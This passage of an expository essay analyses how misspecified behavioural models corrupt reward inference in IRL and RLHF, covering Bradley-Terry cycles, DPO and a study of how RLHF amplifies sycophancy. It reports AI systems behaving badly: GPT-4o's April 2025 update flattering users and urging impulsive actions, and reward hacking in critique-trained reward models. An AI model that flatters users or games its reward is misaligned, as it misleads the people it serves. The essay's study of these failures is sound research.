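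Goals are also hard to infer from behaviour when plans are long. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few mistakes about how the tasks lead to the goal would put it below 99 percent. Selecting models by predictive accuracy may then favour the wrong account of what the person wants. If a shortcut to the goal appears, that account will wrongly predict that the person carries on with the boring task.

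Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a correct account of someone's goal would eventually predict behaviour better than an incorrect one, because it would also predict finer details, such as how a student studies. They reply that researchers had similar hopes for language models built on grammatical trees, but those models predicted the next word less accurately than models that treated text as a plain sequence.

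### Two errors with different consequences

Some wrong behavioural models do little damage. Suppose that a person repeatedly chooses between A and B and picks A 88 percent of the time. The odds are 7.4 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 2. Under Boltzmann rationality,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a reward difference of 2. If the person's β is really 2, the true difference is 1. The learner overstates how much the person cares, but it ranks A above B correctly. With more options, the error stretches every difference by the same factor, so the whole ranking survives.

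Assuming the wrong β rescales the inferred preferences, which matters once a learner combines the preferences of several people. Suppose Ann has a β of 2 and prefers A by 1, while Ben has a β of 0.5 and prefers B by 3. The log-odds of their choices are 2 for A and 1.5 for B. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both and adds their inferred preferences favours A by 0.5, although the true sum favours B by 2.

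Now suppose a person always picks A because they have never heard of B, which they would like better (r_A − r_B = −1). The learner's model assumes that the person compared the two, with β = 1, and its prior for r_A − r_B is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the most probable value of r_A − r_B given the observed choices.

| Observed choices of A | Inferred r_A − r_B | True r_A − r_B |
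|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | −1 |
| 200 | 3.9 | −1 |
| 2,000 | 5.8 | −1 |

The learner wrongly infers that the person dislikes B, and more data make the error larger. Its predictions still improve, because a strong enough preference for A predicts that the person will always pick A.

### Options that the person never considered

A choice set is the set of options a person chooses from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the learner assumes the wrong one. In their example, a shopper overlooks a cheaper package that contains more peanuts and buys an expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packages infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

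They tested the idea in simulation, on four grids of 20 by 20 squares containing varying amounts of lava. Each route starts in one corner, and the goal is in the opposite corner. The true reward depends on how much lava the route crosses, whether it reaches the goal and how long it takes. A simulated person demonstrates the best route in their own choice set. The robot then updates its beliefs about the reward, using the Boltzmann formula and the choice set it assumes the person has.

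Freedman and colleagues compared five relations between the person's real choice set and the one the robot assumes, with 24 randomly drawn cases for each. They measured regret relative to a robot given the real choice set, so regret can be negative if the wrong assumption happens to help.

| Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Best route is in the person's set | Typical effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret |
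|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in all five groups, so the wrong set often did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, with one of the 24 contributing about half of the total. The worst inferences occur when the person's route is the worst one in the robot's assumed set. The robot then concludes the opposite of what the person wants, for example that they prefer long routes through a lot of lava.

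The results in the first two rows mirror each other because exchanging the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and both orders of the pair are equally likely. Real mistakes are unlikely to balance in this way, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic. In a fifth grid, they gave the simulated person the more human bias of considering only routes that end at the goal, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

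They suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes a complete reversal less likely. This would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to include a package that the shopper had not noticed. A large assumed set protects against reversal only if the person compared at least two options, because then the robot's set contains something worse than the one chosen. The person who knew only A had a single option, and a larger assumed set reversed the inference. One advantage of assuming too small a set is that the person may pick something outside it, which reveals the error.

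### A class wide enough to contain the truth

One response is to have the learner infer the behavioural model along with the reward, instead of assuming a particular model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why this does not work by itself. They call the behavioural model a planner, a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. They suppose the learner already knows π completely, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation.

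Even then, every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Several other explanations fit equally well:

- The person has no preferences and simply follows π.
- The person is perfectly rational, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
- The person always picks the worst action, and the reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
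- The person has the true planner and the true reward, but with both reversed.

Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of Bob, who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and not value it at all, and both accounts predict the same behaviour in many situations. An AI assistant that assumed he valued smoking would offer him cigarettes, even if he was addicted and did not value it.

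When hypotheses fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. Applying the planner to the reward yields π, so no pair that explains π can be much simpler than π itself. The first three explanations in the list need only π and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, so we cannot even use simplicity to tell whether the person wants something or its opposite.

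The true pair is probably more complex than the first three. It has to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

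This fault differs from insufficiency because the class of all planner-reward pairs contains the true pair, so the problem is realizable. The learner cannot identify that pair from behaviour alone. More behaviour would not help, because the learner already has the whole policy, and neither would a larger class, because the class already contains every pair. Whatever the learner then does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

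Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share such beliefs, since they often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. A model that allows only one planner may exclude the true one, but the simplest repair, allowing every planner, leaves the reward undetermined. A useful class of planners lies somewhere between these extremes, and its designer has to choose it partly on grounds other than behaviour.

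### Which errors each behavioural model tolerates

If every practical behavioural model is somewhat wrong, designers need to know which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a framework for identifying them, assuming unlimited data. Let f be the learner's assumed behavioural model and g the true one. A person with reward function R* follows the policy g(R*), and the learner returns a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). The error is harmless if R_h is always equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires both reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

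The framework requires that f can reproduce every policy that g produces, so the learner finds a perfect fit even if f is wrong. The error is in the link between reward and behaviour, which nobody observes, and the model can match all the behaviour with the wrong reward. A straight line fitted to a cubic, by contrast, visibly misses the curve once the data cover a wider range.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
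|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without an error |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the best actions are the most probable ones and every action has some chance | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong α |

Only one of the two worked examples meets these conditions. Boltzmann rationality is robust to a person's β being 2 instead of 1, but not to the person never having heard of B, because the best option is then not the most probable one. Optimality does worst because it uses only information about which actions are best, which does not determine the order of the rest.

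None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions change the world if the inferred reward must be exactly equivalent to the true one. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct assumptions would give a similar ranking of policies, but left the question for later work.

### Why small errors can produce large ones

A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that nearly correct parameter values guarantee very little. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the learner's discount rate differs from the person's at all, the distance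 between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to stay within any bound below 0.5. This holds for all three behavioural models and for almost any other that discounts the future at a constant rate.

Suppose, for example, that the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.99 but the true rate is 0.98. Consider a reward term that pays 99 for entering a certain room, charges 1 for each further step there and charges 100 for leaving. At a rate of 0.99, these amounts cancel whether the person stays forever or leaves at some point. The term has no effect on behaviour at that rate, so the learner cannot infer from behaviour whether the person's reward function includes it. But at a rate of 0.98, entering and staying forever is worth 99 − 49 = 50. If all the amounts are a hundred times larger, it is worth 5,000. Behaviour puts no limit on the size of the term, so even a tiny difference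 between the two rates can make it outweigh the real reward.

The same happens if the learner is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose it assumes an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 1,000 for success and −1,000 for failure then averages zero and has no effect on behaviour. If the action really succeeds 51 percent of the time, the same reward averages 20.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour. They prove that no behavioural model in which actions depend continuously on rewards can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the error. For example, a person with a β of 1 who prefers A to B by 0.01 picks A 50.25 percent of the time, and one who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75 percent of the time. Their reward functions are opposites, but their choice rates differ by only half a percentage point. Confusing the two does little harm despite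 the distance of 1, because both people are almost indifferent and lose only 0.01 by getting the other option. Errors from a wrong discount rate are not limited to such small losses.

These theorems all describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate point out that a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if most inferences turn out well. They still find the result for discount rates surprising, because researchers usually pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

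### When better models of people help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also begin with a bad case. They describe the reward by parameters θ and measure the error of the behavioural model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the assumed one. If actions are continuous, for any dataset and any assumed model there is a possible human policy that is almost identical to the assumed one but leads to a badly wrong inferred reward, with a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible value.

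The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, so they add a condition called strong log-concavity. This requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter increases, it cannot become more attractive again as the parameter increases further. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla does not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

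Under this condition, and if the data single out one true θ,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the situations that the person actually meets. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, which reduces the bound on the distance itself by about 30 percent.

The constant c can be small. For a choice between two options with β = 1, c is 0.045 if the reward difference lies between −3 and 3, so the multiplier 2/c is 44. For a range of −5 to 5, the multiplier is 301. The condition can also fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid where moving up is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

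Their experimental results are more encouraging than the size of these constants suggests. The experiments used three small grids in which the only unknown was the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated person either underestimated the 30 percent chance of slipping in a wrong direction or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward, even though Skalse and Abate found that no useful guarantee exists for a wrong discount rate.

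Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. The researchers recorded ten people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a nearly optimal player and gradually blended in the policy trained on human play. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the human policy's share rose.

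Blending is a favourable test because each step brings the model closer to the human policy in every situation. Correcting a behavioural model one bias at a time does not guarantee this. Finding the biases is also hard. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn them from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

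### The assumption that separates the two conclusions

The theorems do not contradict each other, because they allow different sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate's results on discount rates and the effects of actions allow any reward function, including one with the room payments described above. Those payments leave the probability of every action unchanged at the assumed discount rate, so the log-probability does not curve as they grow. Strong log-concavity excludes such terms. They could not arise in Hong and colleagues' experiments, because the learner inferred only one number and that number affected behaviour.

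The two groups also measure closeness differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between parameters, which makes a preference of 0.01 for A nearly identical to a preference of 0.01 for B. Skalse and Abate treat these preferences as opposites because they rank the options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate criticize the parameter distance for this reason and add that, in practice, the data rarely single out one reward function. Hong and colleagues list both points as limitations of their work.

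Which result applies therefore depends on how much the designer already knows. A designer who knows everything about the task except the position of a landing pad nearly meets the conditions of the linear bound, so a better model of the player should help. A designer who wants to learn human values in general can rule out far fewer reward functions, which is closer to the setting of the negative theorems. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of their results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function. If it does not, the designer has replaced a wrong model of behaviour with a wrong model of what people want. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

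## What a single reward score cannot express about preferences

Developers of language models mostly use comparisons to infer what people want. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. This too requires an assumed link between rewards and choices, usually the Bradley-Terry model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. It gives each answer a single number. Some patterns of preference cannot be represented by such numbers, and others fit the formula perfectly but lead to the wrong reward.

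### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means 73 percent and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average over all comparisons of

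−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Each training step therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, with the strongest push where the model ranked the two answers in the wrong order.

With unlimited data, the score differences would match the log-odds of every pair if any set of scores could. Ten answers form 45 pairs but have only nine independent score differences, so most possible sets of preferences have no matching scores.

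### Preference cycles

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. This can happen if a different quality decides each comparison, for example accuracy in one, brevity in another and tone in the third. The log-odds of each win are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so they sum to 2.54 around the cycle. For any scores, however,

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

No reward model of this form can represent the cycle, however large its network is. If the three pairs occur equally often in the data, the best-fitting model gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50 percent chance that either answer in a pair is preferred.

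The reason becomes clear from the condition for the minimum of the loss. With equal sampling and free choice of scores, the best fit satisfies, for each answer i,

Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j P(i beats j).

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's total win rate and rank the answers by it. Voting theorists call this ranking method a Borda count. In the cycle, every answer wins 70 percent of its comparisons with one rival and 30 percent with the other, for an average of 50 percent.

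The result also depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. That order contradicts the majority in two of the three pairs, while the order A, B, C would contradict it in only one.

### Hidden context

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds of them then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The raters differ, but the reward model receives only their pooled choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the reward model's input.

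Hidden context can make a reward score misleading even with only two answers. Suppose 55 percent of raters are specialists, who value a technical answer 3 units more than a plain one. The other 45 percent are lay readers, who cannot follow the technical answer and value the plain one 20 units more. If each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, specialists pick the technical answer 95 percent of the time and lay readers almost never do. The technical answer therefore wins 52.4 percent of all comparisons and scores 0.10 higher. But averaged over all raters, the plain answer is better by 7.35 units.

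If the lay readers' loss were 200 instead of 20, the comparisons would hardly change, because these readers already choose the plain answer almost every time. A developer who wanted to maximize average benefit, which may not be the right aim, could not infer it from these choices. The reward model predicts the vote correctly but is insufficient for decisions that depend on how much each answer matters to each group.

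### Differences that raters overlook

Raters may also agree about what matters and fail to notice it. An answer can be fluent and contain an error that takes ten minutes to find. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds of a choice between answers i and j as

ℓ_ij = η_ij + β_ij (R_i − R_j).

Here R is the reward a person would assign after weighing everything relevant, β_ij measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η_ij is a default tendency, such as a liking for the answer shown first. β_ij resembles the degree of rationality in the Boltzmann model, except that it can differ from pair to pair. A true difference in R of 0.1 with β_ij = 2 and a true difference of 2 with β_ij = 0.1 both produce a 55 percent majority, so the Bradley-Terry model scores both pairs as near ties.

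Xing proves that scores can match the log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared answers. This condition holds when all pairs get equal attention and there are no defaults, because equal attention only rescales the rewards, but it generally fails when attention is unequal. When the condition fails and all the log-odds are small, the fit converges to a weighted least-squares projection, which gives the score differences closest to the observed log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs.

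The best-fitting score differences can rank the options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the data contain each pair equally often. The table uses one of the attention levels for which the example works.

| Pair | True difference | Raters who choose the better answer | Best fit's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
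| B against C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, the majority prefers the better option, yet the reward model ranks B above A even though A is better. B wins 64 percent of its comparisons overall and A only 60 percent, because B's advantage over C is easy to see.

A model can also pass the cycle test and still learn the wrong reward. Suppose attention is equal, with β = 0.5, and raters share a liking for confident wording that adds 1.2 to the log-odds of choosing a confident answer. A careful answer whose true reward is higher by 1 then has log-odds of 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 against a confident one and wins only 33 percent of the time. If each answer's bonus for confident wording is the same in every comparison, the Bradley-Terry model can represent the choices exactly by including that bonus in its scores. More comparisons of the same kind would therefore not correct the error.

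A richer class does not solve this by itself. Xing shows that for any set of rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices perfectly, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that any reward function can explain any behaviour. Low attention also increases the amount of data a learner needs. Even without defaults, telling which of two answers is better with at most a 5 percent chance of error takes at least 3.24 / (βδ)² comparisons, where β is attention and δ is the size of the true difference. If attention falls to a tenth of its value, this minimum rises a hundredfold.

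Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Without ties and rarely compared pairs, the data covered 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where a single score per model was correct (p = 0.008). A single score therefore misfits these votes, but only slightly. After a rough correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, against 0.12 bits in the 70 percent cycle. Counting ties as half wins weakened the evidence to p = 0.06. Xing acknowledges that the votes pool many prompts and voters, so the cycles may come from this mixing rather than from inattention.

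### Direct preference optimization

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimizes a policy against a reward model, with a penalty for diverging from the base policy π₀. If the policy could take any form, the result would be

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(λ r(x, y)),

where λ is the strength of optimization and grows as the penalty shrinks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns this formula around. It treats (1/λ) log(π/π₀) as the reward and fits the policy to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, so it needs no separate reward model.

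DPO's shortcut narrows the model class to the rewards implied by some setting of the policy's parameters. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO finds the member of this class closest to the true reward, with each pair weighted by its share of the data. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise centers on how closely such scores can approximate the true log-odds.

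Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and chooses the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The base policy has θ = 0, so each answer has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, the first wins most of them because its reward is higher, and DPO raises θ to match. With λ = 1, θ ends near 1, which gives the first answer a probability of 67 percent and the best answer 9 percent. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

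These preferences contain no cycle and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the failure comes from the policy class. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, DPO would lower θ and favour the best answer. A separate reward model that scores each answer independently would also learn the right order, and reinforcement learning within the same policy class would then lower θ. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant of DPO that adds auxiliary variables to the loss, which let the implied reward move outside the narrow class in controlled directions. The variant predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

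*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) identifies a weakness in the loss itself. Suppose people always prefer one of two nearly synonymous answers, but the network can separate their scores by at most 0.01. The lowest possible loss is then 0.688, for a model that ranks the answers correctly, while a model that scores them equally, and so does not rank them at all, has a loss of 0.693. Mohri and Zhong conclude that for networks of this kind, a nearly minimal loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. Their theorem concerns the worst case, and mistakes between near-synonyms often matter little.

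### How training amplifies a liking for agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even if it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from the raters' choices to the trained policy. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their main theorem concerns the ideal policy in the formula above:

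change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(λr)) / E[e^(λr)],

where the covariance and the expectation are over answers from the base policy. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(λr) and rescales, so agreement becomes more common exactly if agreeing answers have the higher average of e^(λr).

Suppose the base policy agrees 30 percent of the time, and agreeing answers all score 0.5 more than correcting ones. Agreement rises to 41 percent at optimization strength λ = 1 and to 76 percent at λ = 4. More optimization can also reduce agreement. Suppose instead that agreeing answers all score 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Weak optimization still increases agreement, because agreeing answers have the higher average score, but strong optimization reduces it by concentrating on the few correcting answers that score 3.

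To explain why agreeing answers would score higher, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and data are unlimited, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average reward for correction by exactly this amount. The reward model has then learned the raters' bias accurately, as in the example of confident wording.

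If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the average log-odds and the difference in best-fitting scores can have opposite signs. In the paper's counterexample, answers a and b agree with the user, and answers c and d correct the user. Raters' preferences form a cycle, in which they prefer b to d 98 percent of the time, d to c 94 percent and c to b 64 percent. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, mainly because of the strong preference for b over d, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.066. The misfit helps the user in this example, but if the labels of the two groups are swapped, raters favour correction on average and the reward model favours agreement.

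Shapira and colleagues also bound the effect of such a misfit. Any average bias towards agreement above 0.22 in log-odds will also appear in the reward if all the relevant probabilities, true and fitted, lie between 10 and 90 percent and the model's predictions are wrong by 2 percentage points on average. The misfit in the Arena votes was small, so if reward data are similar, a strong bias among raters is a more likely cause of sycophancy than the Bradley-Terry model's misfit.

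To see how common such rewards are, they took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief or an unfounded objection. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, and the larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. The agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions, so part of the gap in scores may reflect differences in style.

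### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

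The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

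The feedback is the best-supported cause. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time, but not whether the advice turns out well. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This fits Manheim's definition of insufficiency because the signal left out a factor that came to matter once training optimized for the signal.

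There is less evidence against the form of the reward. OpenAI trains on several weighted signals, and changing the weights can reverse the overall incentive. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for false agreement and user feedback adds 1.5. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, false agreement lowers the total score by 0.25 points, but with equal weights it raises the score by 0.25. The earlier version also used weighted rewards and was less sycophantic, so such rewards can restrain sycophancy. A single setting may still fit users poorly because their preferences differ. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, that one default could not capture every preference among 500 million weekly users.

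The incentive affected the model's behaviour through optimization, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the company optimized harder than before. Shapira and colleagues proved that even weak optimization increases agreement once agreeing answers score higher on average. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish tests of each change in isolation, so it remains uncertain how much each one contributed.

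### Richer targets

One response to these problems is to replace the single score with a pairwise preference model, which takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent any cycle of preferences, but it does not identify which answer is best overall. Nash learning addresses this by treating the choice of a policy as a game. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the aim as a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy.

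The table applies both methods to examples from this section, with equally frequent comparisons, and to a cycle with unequal majorities.

| Preferences | Highest single score | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, each 70% | All three tied | Each answer a third of the time |
| A beats B 90%, B beats C 60%, C beats A 60% | A | C two thirds of the time, A and B a sixth each |
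| Unequal attention, with every majority right | B, although A is best | A |
| 55% specialists, 45% lay readers | Technical answer | Technical answer |
| Shared liking for confident wording | Confident answer | Confident answer |

Nash learning fixes the errors caused by forcing pairwise preferences into scores. In the last two rows, however, the majority preference is itself wrong, and modeling it more faithfully does not correct it. Raheja and Pochhi report an algorithm that reliably converges to the Nash solution. Their result shows that developers can compute Nash policies, but it leaves open how much better those policies' answers are.

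A distributional reward model accounts for the lay readers more directly by estimating a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single number. According to *Distributional Preference Learning*, this helps to detect hidden context and lets a cautious optimizer avoid answers that some people would rate very badly. The range is hard to estimate from comparisons, because a 52.4 percent majority could come from the specialists and lay readers above or from a population that is almost indifferent. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers rather than pairwise choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* also leaves open when its estimates are accurate.

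Developers can instead collect more information with each judgment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models that write a critique before choosing an answer. Even when they chose correctly, the critique was flawed in 26 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A random guess between two answers is right half the time, so a correct label is weak evidence of sound judgment. Wang and colleagues then trained two smaller models with an extra reward for making the same main points as a human critique. Both chose more accurately on held-out comparisons than models trained on the labels alone.

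This is good evidence that written reasons contain useful information that labels lack. But the extra reward is also a proxy, because another language model scores how well the critiques match. A version that rewarded only the share of human points covered tended to cause reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task better. A rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge checks separately, also makes the reasons explicit, but it helps only with qualities that someone thought to list and that the judge can recognize.

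Response times could help distinguish a close call from a clear one. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how large the difference was. Their response times did reflect its size, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. But this was a visual task with a known right answer. A rater who overlooks a subtle error in a fluent text may well choose quickly, which would wrongly suggest a clear difference.

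## Whether larger models outgrow the problem

Pairwise models, written critiques and response times all change what a reward model produces or learns from. A simpler response to insufficiency is to keep the design and make the network larger. Some researchers expect this to be enough, because a large network can express almost any relationship. Others think no model can be large enough, because every model is smaller than the world that contains it.

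### The case for scale

In 1989, the mathematician George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough units. Each unit applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs. Later versions of this universal approximation theorem cover a very common kind of unit whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line.

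A network of these units approximates a curve with straight pieces. Ten pieces of equal width match the cubic x − 0.05x³ to within 0.19 everywhere between −5 and 5, and a hundred match it to within 0.002. The best single line for the same range is off by 2.50 at x = 5.

Ge and colleagues, who study distribution shift, remarked in 2023 that large models come close to containing the truth. If they are right, learning problems become nearly realizable as networks grow, and most of the remaining error is estimation error. We can then learn little about networks with billions of parameters from the failures of straight lines and one-parameter policies. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models withstood optimization better, which fits this view.

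### The case for permanent insufficiency

*Embedded Agency* compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind, so he is unsure only about which game he is playing. Emmy is part of the environment she wants to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

In the standard account of Bayesian learning, a learner starts with a set of possible worlds and discards those that its observations contradict. The method relies on the true world being in the set, but Emmy cannot store even one hypothesis that is right in every detail. Her set of hypotheses is therefore always misspecified, and guarantees that assume realizability do not apply to her.

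Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known theoretical agent that escapes this difficulty. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and under some assumptions it does reasonably well in all of them. But no computer can run AIXI, so it is more powerful than anything it models. A real computer remains part of the world it models, however large it grows.

Suppose that a world consists of 20 switches and an agent's memory takes up 10 of them. The world has 1,048,576 possible states and the memory has 1,024, so each memory state has to represent 1,024 world states on average. If the memory took up 15 switches, each of its states would still have to represent 32. Manheim draws a similar conclusion about control from Conant and Ashby's theorem. Making a model larger may not even narrow the gap if the world contains other learning systems that are also growing.

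The argument is convincing for complete models of the world, but most tasks require modeling only a particular relationship. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when an odd number of 20 switches are on. An agent that inspects the switches one by one can predict the lamp perfectly with a single bit of memory, which it flips each time it finds a switch on. A tiny model can thus capture a relationship that depends on every part of a much larger system. Whether a model is too small depends on how far the relationship can be compressed, which the size of the world does not determine.

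### Size, format and training

Both arguments concern how much a model can hold. In practice, three different limits can make a learned model insufficient.

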